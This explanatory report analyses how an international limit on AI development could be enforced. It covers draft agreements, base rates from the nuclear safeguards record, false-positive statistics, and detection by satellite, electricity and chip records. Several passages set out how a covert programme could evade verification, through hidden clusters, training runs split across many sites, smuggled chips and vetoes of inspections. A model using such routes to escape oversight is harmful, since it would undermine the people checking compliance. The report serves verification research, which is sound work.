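# Suspected covert AI development: base rates, false accusations and missed cases

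## What enforcement against covert AI development would involve

Covert AI development is the building of AI systems in breach of an international limit, by someone who hides the work from those who check compliance. No binding international limit on AI development appears to exist yet, but researchers have drafted such limits in some detail. Anyone enforcing one would have to decide which suspicions to pursue, on what evidence and how far, as in nuclear and chemical arms control. Real violations are probably rare among the monitored sites, so most suspicious sites may turn out to be innocent even where the detection methods are good. A government that accuses freely will often be wrong and may lose the international support on which the limit depends, but if it waits for certainty, it may learn of a programme too late to stop it.

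### Why states might limit AI, and whether they have

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and think that developers are not on track to keep such a system under control. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. A government that does not share that fear could still want a limit for other reasons they also give: the misuse of AI for biological weapons, and AI capabilities that weaken nuclear deterrence and reward a first strike. They concede that a halt would have serious drawbacks, since the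 world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets.

A limit in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but their plans would not restrict its development. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a channel to report AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that specialists expected the two governments to notify each other of accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, but did not expect comprehensive rules.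 HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that both sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, but the guardrails in its headline are unconfirmed and have no stated terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Three days before the meeting,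 the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. As of December 2026, there is therefore no publicly known limit to enforce, and any description of enforcement has to draw on proposals.

### What a covert programme would have to break

The MIRI draft and its main alternative, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, both work by controlling computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on what AI systems can do, which would be better targeted, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors can, however, count chips. AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier developers need thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic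 chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts a similar proxy, the amount of computing used in a model's initial training.

A fixed computing threshold lets through more capable systems over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third each year. Their draft would therefore also ban some research into training methods, but a team that broke this ban might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

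The draft agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

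The hardware rule makes the training rule hard to evade, because small clusters are slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days, and one of 10,000 a little over a day. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. They do not expect a single run just past the threshold to be catastrophic, because they set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger. But they based it on the algorithms of mid-2025, and on the trend they cite, the same amount of computing would now produce a more capable model.

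A covert AI programme is AI development that breaks an agreed limit and that its sponsors hide from those who check compliance. The draft's prohibitions are broader. For example, a university that failed to declare a cluster of 20 H100s would break the hardware rule even if it only ran old models on them and developed nothing. Enforcers would not need to prove intent, because Article II presumes that unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence.

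The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the scenario *AI 2040 Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would slow AI development and keep it visible. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the essayist Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, outlines how. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together, and the plan would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

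Under Plan A, a powerful training run would be lawful at an audited site, or "whitesite". A covert programme would either use chips that a government had kept out of the whitesites or operate inside one, where its staff would have to deceive the auditors. Alexander assumes that each side will hide as many chips as it can, perhaps 1.5% of those that exist.

### From a flag to a penalty

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force, and American analysts notice a warehouse in western China that draws as much power as several thousand AI chips would need but appears on no register of declared sites. The analysts could flag the warehouse, which would mark it for further investigation but would not be a finding of guilt. They would need nobody's permission, because the United States and China would each run their own verification through their own intelligence services. They could also pass the lead to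 the agreement's staff, the Coalition Technical Body. But that body would have to share everything it receives with both governments, including the one under suspicion, so an agency with a well-placed source might prefer to withhold the lead.

Any member state could, on its own authority, ask China for clarification. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure, allows ten days for an answer. Even in five days, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete four illegal training runs.

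Even an innocent government might be unable to clear itself at this stage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of checking AI agreements. China could show what the warehouse holds but could hardly prove that no other warehouse exists. The report also lists a trade-off between transparency and security. If the warehouse holds military computers, Beijing may prefer to remain under suspicion than reveal them.

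If Washington is not satisfied with the answer, it can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The Executive Council decides by consensus whether to allow it, and the Council's only initial members are the United States and China. China would therefore have to approve both the inspection of its own warehouse and the inspectors. Once the Council had agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The same rules would apply if China asked to inspect an American site. A site in Brazil would be easier to inspect, because Brazil would have no vote unless the Council had admitted it as a member. A veto would be weak evidence of cheating, since a government with a legitimate secret would have the same reason to cast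 one.

The draft has no separate accusation stage. The Executive Council determines whether a violation occurred, again by consensus, so either power could block a formal finding against itself. Washington would more likely make the charge publicly on its own. A mistake becomes a false accusation at this point, because the term covers only formal or public charges of cheating against a party that was complying, not mistaken flags that stay confidential.

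After a finding, the Executive Council could impose closer monitoring, require the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Article XII lets any member state take such action without a recommendation if it has "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement or is about to. Except in an emergency, the state should first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably block any censure of its own actions.

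The United States would need Chinese consent to inspect the warehouse but could bomb it on its own judgement. Scher and colleagues hope that the tight deadlines will persuade states to wait for rulings, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks is necessary for its security. They do not specify how probable a violation must be to meet the standard of "credible evidence", or of the "credible information" that a challenge inspection requires.

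*Introducing Plan A* describes audits but not how a suspicion would lead to a penalty, and there would be no world regulator to set that process. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust evidence standards and dispute-resolution bodies, among much else. His objection seems right, and it applies to the MIRI draft as well.

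### Four outcomes

Any method of flagging sites can find a covert programme or miss it, and can clear an innocent site or wrongly flag it. In an example with invented numbers, 10 of 1,000 facilities hide a covert programme, and the method flags 8 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 innocent sites.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Covert programme (10 sites) | 8 real programmes found | 2 real programmes missed |
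| No covert programme (990 sites) | 99 innocent sites flagged | 891 innocent sites cleared |

The base rate is the share of a stated population that hosts a covert programme, before taking the new evidence into account. In this example it is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the probability that the method flags a facility with a covert programme (here 80%), and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a facility without one (here 10%). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there is a covert programme than if there is none. For a flag, it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Precision is the share of flagged facilities that host a covert programme, here 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

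The chance of guilt after a flag is below 8%, even though the method catches 80% of covert programmes. A minister who hears the 80% figure may confuse sensitivity with precision and take it to be the chance of guilt.

Real cases would be less clear-cut than those in the table. A programme at a flagged site can still count as missed if the requests and vetoes take longer than the training, because a missed programme is one that nobody detects in time for a response to prevent the harm. Inspections would also be scarce. If all 107 flagged sites were in one country, the MIRI draft's cap of 20 visits a year would spread the inspections over more than five years, and inspectors who chose sites at random would find one or two programmes a year.

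## How common covert programmes are likely to be

The example of 1,000 facilities assumed a base rate of 1%. Under a real agreement, someone would have to estimate the rate, and the estimate would depend on what they counted.

### One programme, five base rates

Suppose an AI agreement with 190 member states has been in force for ten years. In that time there has been one covert programme, which occupied one data centre for one year. The members have 1,000 data centres between them, and only five own enough chips to train a large model. A flagging method with a false-positive rate of 10% has picked out the guilty data centre and about 100 innocent ones. These invented numbers give five different base rates.

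| Population | Size | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Member states, over the ten years | 190 | 0.5% |
| State-years (one state for one year) | 1,900 | 0.05% |
| States able to train a large model | 5 | 20% |
| Data centres | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged data centres | 101 | 1% |

The highest rate is nearly 400 times the lowest, although all five describe the same programme. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many populations, and the thing being measured is more common in some than in others. The decision at hand usually narrows the choice of population, though no formula picks the right one. An official assigning inspectors to data centres needs the rate per data centre. A minister wondering whether anyone will break the agreement in the next decade needs the rate per state, mainly for the five states that could do it.

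The 1% for flagged sites already takes the flag into account. An analyst who applied the flag's likelihood ratio of 8 to that 1% would count the flag twice and wrongly arrive at about 7%.

The population also has to include the places where a programme might be hidden. A secret warehouse would not be on a register of declared data centres, so the rate among registered sites could be zero even in a country that was cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state evading a limit could spread a single training run over many data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each. If the programme in the example used ten sites, the rate per data centre would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the rate per state would stay the same.

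### The nuclear record

Nuclear safeguards provide the closest thing to a track record on covert programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and requires these states to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material under a "comprehensive safeguards agreement". The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can formally find a state in non-compliance with its agreement, and must then report the state to the UN Security Council.

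Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, lists six states that the IAEA Board has found in non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). Some lists give 2005 for Iran because the Board made its finding that September and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006 (JNS, *In first since 2005, IAEA declares Iran in nuclear noncompliance*). Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) reported a new finding against Iran in June 2025. The Board's earlier resolutions on Iran, from 2020 onwards, had not found non-compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The 2025 finding brings the total to seven findings against six states.

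The denominator is about 6,400 state-years under comprehensive safeguards agreements, an unofficial total added up by hand. It covers the 182 states that the IAEA counted as having these agreements in force during 2024, plus North Korea, whose agreement is also listed as in force in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023). That list gives the date each agreement took effect, and the total counts the years from those dates to the end of 2025.

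- Per state: 6 ÷ 183 = 3.3%
- Per state-year: 6 ÷ 6,400 = 0.09%

With today's membership, the second figure would mean one new violator about every six years. But six cases is a small sample. If findings came at random and at a steady rate, the record would be reasonably compatible with any true rate between about 0.03% and 0.2% per state-year.

Other defensible counts would change the share of states. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases, adding South Korea and Egypt, which would raise the share to 4.4%. The Board made no formal finding against those two, though *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* argues that both were effectively cases of non-compliance. The Arms Control Association also reports that most observers consider only five of the eight serious, and counting only those would lower the share to 2.7%.

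The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. In mid-2025, 99 states had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most routine checks on countries with little or no nuclear material (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). None of the six violators has one. Excluding those 99 states gives 6 in 84, or 7.1%, more than twice the original figure.

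The IAEA Board can find a state non-compliant without establishing that it has a secret weapons programme. Inspectors are unlikely to come across a bomb, as Carlson points out, so the rules allow the Board to act when the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. A refusal to cooperate can be enough. The 2025 resolution on Iran rested on the country's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Some of the six findings might therefore not be comparable to a covert AI programme.

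An inspector who wants to know how many states are cheating today has to convert the annual figure, because it measures how often new cases come to light. If violations began at a rate of 0.09% per state-year and each lasted ten years, about 0.9% of states would be cheating at any given time, compared with 0.09% if each lasted one year.

### Why the true number of violations is probably higher

A violation enters the count only if someone discovers it and the Board then acts. If the IAEA and national intelligence services exposed half of all violators, there were 12 violators, or 6.6% of states. If they exposed a quarter, there were 24, or 13%. Nobody can work out the real fraction from the list of findings, because the list leaves out the missed cases.

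In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) note that safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme before its discovery in 1991. But they think that inspections and national intelligence together kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War, because weapons material was hard to get and the plants that make it were hard to hide.

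For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in only 75 of the 182 states. Many of the other 107 have not accepted the additional inspection rights that the agency needs to look for undeclared material, so the lack of this conclusion does not mean that it suspects them. For 13 states with an outdated form of the small quantities protocol, the IAEA can no longer draw any conclusion. Three treaty parties had no comprehensive agreement in force in mid-2025, although EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026.

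A state can also block inspections. Britain and three other governments complained in a joint statement (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026) that Iran had kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites for a year. They added that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The count of violators would stay at six whatever Iran did with the uranium that year.

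At least six states therefore broke their safeguards agreements. Fewer than six may have had weapons programmes, because of the looser standard for a finding.

### Estimating a rate from no cases

AI has no such list of violators because no agreement has been in force for states to break. The lack of recorded violations therefore doesn't show that cheating would be rare.

Once an agreement had been running for some time, a record without violations would help put an upper limit on how often they occur. A common way to calculate this limit is the rule of three. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of producing a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a violation, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

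Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess rather than an upper limit. It starts by assuming that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After *k* violations in *n* trials, it puts the chance of a violation in the next trial at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 1/(*n* + 2) if there have been none.

The next table applies both rules to five years without a violation, assuming for the moment that any violation would have come to light.

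| Who counts | State-years | Laplace's estimate per state-year | Ceiling from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 190 members | 950 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Five capable states | 25 | 3.7% | 12% |
| The United States and China | 10 | 8.3% | 30% |

(With only ten trials the rule of three is a rough approximation, and the exact ceiling is 26%.)

The first row looks reassuring only because 185 of the 190 members could not have trained a large model anyway. Their compliance is almost no evidence about the other five. For the two states that matter most, five years with no sign of cheating would still be compatible with a one-in-four chance of cheating each year.

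The IAEA Board has found no new state in non-compliance with nuclear safeguards since Syria in 2011, but this is not enough to show that the rate has fallen. From 2012 to 2025 there were about 2,500 state-years without a new violator, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.12% per state per year. The long-run average of 0.09% is below that limit, so the recent record is consistent with an unchanged rate.

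Both rules also assume that the trials are independent and that inspectors would notice a violation. If inspectors visit 1,000 data centres, find nothing and never miss a covert programme, the ceiling is 0.3%. If they would catch only one in five, the 1,000 visits count as only 200, and the ceiling rises to 1.5%. Independence is a harder problem, because one government might decide for hundreds of its data centres at once whether to cheat. In that case, 1,000 visits in two countries could be closer to two observations than to a thousand.

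Neither rule helps before an agreement exists, because there are no trials to count. The rule of three divides by zero, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half whatever is chosen as a trial. If each data centre is a trial, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that any particular one hides a covert programme, which is not credible. Any estimate made today has to come from a comparison with something else.

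### How well the nuclear rate carries over to AI

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is limited because the 183 states do not include the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, whose agreements with the IAEA are voluntary. Two of those five are the United States and China, which an AI limit would bind more than any other countries. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI tend to treat as one. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, while arms-control treaties let rival powers check each other's weapons. A Chinese–American AI limit would look more like an arms-control treaty, and the IAEA's six findings are little help in estimating how often great powers break such treaties.

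Incentives differ as well. Allison and Herzog, drawing on earlier research, say proliferation depends on both willingness and opportunity. Most of the 183 states probably lacked at least one. A leading AI power would have the opportunity, since it would already have the chips and researchers. It might also believe that a secret lead would be decisive. *Mechanisms to Verify* predicts that some governments will see a strategic advantage in cheating, and calls the risk of defection substantial.

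However, a government that shared Scher and colleagues' fear of losing control of a superintelligent system would have a reason not to build one in secret, because doing so would endanger the government itself. A bomb poses no comparable threat to its owner. But some governments might sign for other reasons, such as slowing down a rival, and this fear would not restrain them. It is hard to tell in advance which governments share it.

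The clearest difference is commercial demand, which usually explains a hall full of AI chips, whereas there are few innocent reasons to build a uranium enrichment plant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, enough for 200 clusters of 10,000.

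Growth in commercial data centres could push the two main base rates in opposite directions. The share of data centres that house covert programmes falls unless those programmes multiply just as fast. But the share of states that cheat might rise, because a government that wanted to cheat would find the equipment easier to get. An enforcer who had only the rate per data centre could see it fall and wrongly conclude that fewer states were cheating.

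Finally, very few states could run a serious programme. With 183 states an average can be informative even if it fits no single country well. With two, it matters enormously which annual rate one assumes:

| Assumed chance that each state starts a covert programme in a given year | Chance that the United States, China or both do so within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.09% (the nuclear average) | 2% |
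| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |

The nuclear evidence cannot show which row is right. For the leading AI states, the average is more likely to be too low than too high, because it comes largely from countries with less motive and less equipment. The IAEA counts only states, so the average also leaves out companies, which could run covert AI programmes without their governments' knowledge.

A government would be wrong, though, to pick the bottom row just because an undetected programme could be a catastrophe. Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The government should consider the potential harm when deciding how to respond, but if it also raised its probability estimate because of that harm, it would be counting the harm twice. The rate would also depend on how likely cheats were to be caught, so enforcement would change it.

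### What chip smuggling adds

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced AI chips to China despite US export restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power, and enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

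Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these. If the median is right, that is a little under half of the total. The documented count is therefore a lower bound here too, though in this case analysts can at least try to estimate the missing part.

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases, so if it misjudged the share that goes undetected, its total would be wrong too. Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, although two countries'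 trade figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

None of this shows a state breaking an AI agreement. Export controls are American law, and China never promised to observe them, though a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip may be helping someone to break that law. The United States can also change which sales count as smuggling, even if nobody in China does anything differently. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and a new rule followed in January, so a shipment that would have been smuggling in November could be a licensed sale a few months later. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

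An agreement would change the Chinese government's position. At present it has little reason to help Washington enforce a policy designed to hold China back. Under a treaty, it would have accepted the limit and be responsible for enforcing it at home, and hidden chips would risk whatever it had gained by signing. Smuggling might then become rarer, or smugglers might start to supply a state programme.

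Chip smuggling shows that a covert programme could obtain hardware. Brokers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips across borders against the wishes of the country with the most influence over the supply. This weakens any estimate that assumes chips are as hard to obtain as weapons-grade uranium, and it means that many chips could already be missing from official records when an agreement takes effect. Smuggling is much weaker evidence that anyone would be willing to run a covert programme, because a smuggled chip may well end up running an ordinary commercial service. Even if a third of China's computing power had arrived illegally, that would not mean that a third of its data centres would hide a covert programme under a treaty.

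### From states to facilities

It is unclear whether anyone has published a probability that a state would run a covert AI programme. The summary of *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a "substantial" risk but puts no number on it. Plan A assumes for planning purposes that both sides would hide some chips, but a government could hide chips without training anything on them. Allison and Herzog model a race between concealment and detection, but for nuclear weapons. They chose the starting values, 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, as plausible relative positions, and say the model is not meant to predict anything.

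An enforcer would therefore have to start from a guess about states and turn it into a rate for facilities. It would multiply the chance that a programme exists by the number of sites the programme would use, then divide by the total number of facilities. The middle row of the last table gives an 18% chance that the United States, China or both start a programme within ten years. Assuming 1,000 facilities and at most one programme, the base rate would be about 0.02% if the programme used a single site and about 0.2% if it used ten. Even if a ten-site programme were certain to exist, the rate would be only 1%.

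The 1% in the opening example is therefore towards the high end for all data centres. Rates of several per cent are plausible only for a narrower group, such as large sites that use a lot of power and are not on any register.

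## What raises suspicion, and how often it would be wrong

To narrow thousands of buildings down to a few suspicious ones, an enforcer could use satellites, electricity meters and sales records to look for what a covert programme would need, such as cooling, power and chips. But plenty of lawful businesses need the same things, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured how often the proposed methods would flag those businesses by mistake.

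### Satellite and thermal images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs bulky cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an observer could see at data centres of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
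| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into a building of about 2,000 m². A cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. That 3% is the closest figure to a measured false-positive rate for satellite images. An analyst who flagged every smaller building with a cooling tower would wrongly flag about 3,000 in every 100,000. Counting only large arrays of towers on the ground would flag fewer.

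Software could search for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that this is a single analysis. It also measures only sensitivity, so it is unclear how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested image-recognition models on free satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 10 metres. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centres. F1 combines the share of real data centres that the model recognised with the share of its "data centre" labels that were correct. If the two shares were equal, the model would have missed about 22 of every 100 data centres and been wrong in about 22 of every 100 "data centre" labels.

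But every picture was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, such as an airport, a solar farm or a substation. The model never had to tell a data centre from a warehouse or an office block, and those buildings would probably cause most of the false flags in a real search, so the score can't be converted into a false-positive rate for such a search. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the volunteer-made map used to check the model's answers.

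Infrared cameras can detect the heat that data centres give off. Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding hidden data centres (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). But steelworks and cryptocurrency mines are hot too, and a hot roof shows only that something underneath uses a lot of energy. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, but research on what such images reveal about data centres is at an early stage.

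### What satellites showed at Ajman and Memphis

An analyst might also flag a site because a company's account of it does not match satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* made this comparison for two large data centres.

The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a satellite image from the previous day shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the first phase would end in December 2026.

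The study suggests that Khazna was optimistic, wanted publicity or meant something else by "steel structures". These explanations are all more likely than concealment, since the company was exaggerating its progress. The images also show fenced construction yards at the site in May 2024, five months before the announcement. If an agreement had required states to declare new data centres, an analyst could have mistaken those yards for secret construction.

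The second site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs about 200,000 AI chips. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an image from October shows 12. The study calls the extra turbines a clear violation of the permit, so the mismatch did reveal a breach, but of a local permit rather than a limit on AI.

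Estimates of size can also be too rough to test a declaration. Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment to estimate that Colossus could draw between 200 and 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW, so an enforcer who relied on the top of that range would conclude that xAI was hiding 200 MW.

An enforcer who treated every mismatch as a sign of a covert programme would have flagged both sites. Two well-documented sites cannot provide an error rate, but they show that companies have ordinary reasons for giving inaccurate accounts. Some mismatches involve no false statement. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes that an image may be out of date, an address may belong to another building on the same campus, and maps may not yet include a new site.

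According to the Federation's study, satellite images are better for tracking known sites than for finding unknown ones, because even very large data centres can look too generic to identify.

### Electricity use

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas data centres run around the clock. An analyst with access to a utility's records could therefore look for customers with high, steady demand.

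That search would also find smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to distinguish from AI data centres, because they are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US government has identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average mine could draw 75 MW, as much as a data centre with 75,000 H100s. The problem is worse for small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

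Even if the analyst correctly identified a data centre, it might host websites or bank records. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating how many calculations a site has done from its total energy consumption. If the site contained AI chips, the result could show roughly whether it was large enough to break a computing limit. But answering the public's questions with a permitted model also takes many calculations, and the analyst could not distinguish that from training a banned model by energy consumption alone. No error rate seems to have been published for this method.

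### Chip inventories and sales records

Missing AI chips are currently normal, though they might seem more suspicious than unexplained electricity use because chips have far fewer uses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the others are attributed to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these 3.4 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

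Flagging every chip without a known owner would put more than a fifth of these chips under suspicion. Most of the flagged chips probably belong to companies that nobody has catalogued, sit in a dealer's stock or have broken down. Knowing which company owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

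Wasil and colleagues propose watching customs records for a sudden surge in imports. They say imports far beyond the needs of a region's declared facilities would indicate non-compliance. That seems too strong, because importers also stock up before a new tariff or export rule takes effect, and some shipments are only passing through. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that banks could report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, but the largest buyers are companies building ordinary data centres.

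The false-positive rate would depend on how complete the records were. If an agreement had tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, a missing shipment would be rare and therefore much stronger evidence than it is today.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

An insider can report what a building is for, which satellite images cannot show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and financial rewards. The proposal follows the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

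An honest insider who works on one part of a classified military computing project may wrongly assume that the rest is illegal, when the government is only running permitted models in secret. Large rewards could also attract exaggerated or invented reports. The Commission's payments don't show how common such reports would be, because it pays only for information that leads to a penalty.

Intelligence agencies could intercept communications or look for unusual hiring and chip rentals. But lawful AI companies also hire researchers, rent chips and keep their plans confidential. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence are. Their main concern is that these methods would miss violations. False reports add to the uncertainty.

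Scher also lists polygraph tests for researchers and officials. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He argues that even weak or unreliable signals could usefully prompt further investigation, but that depends on how weak they are. Suppose that 60% of people hiding a covert programme would fail the test, along with 40% of innocent people. A failed test would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 1% probability that someone is hiding a programme to only about 1.5%.

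### Why a failed technical check does not prove cheating

At a declared data centre, an enforcer would already know about the chips and would want to check what they were computing. But as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

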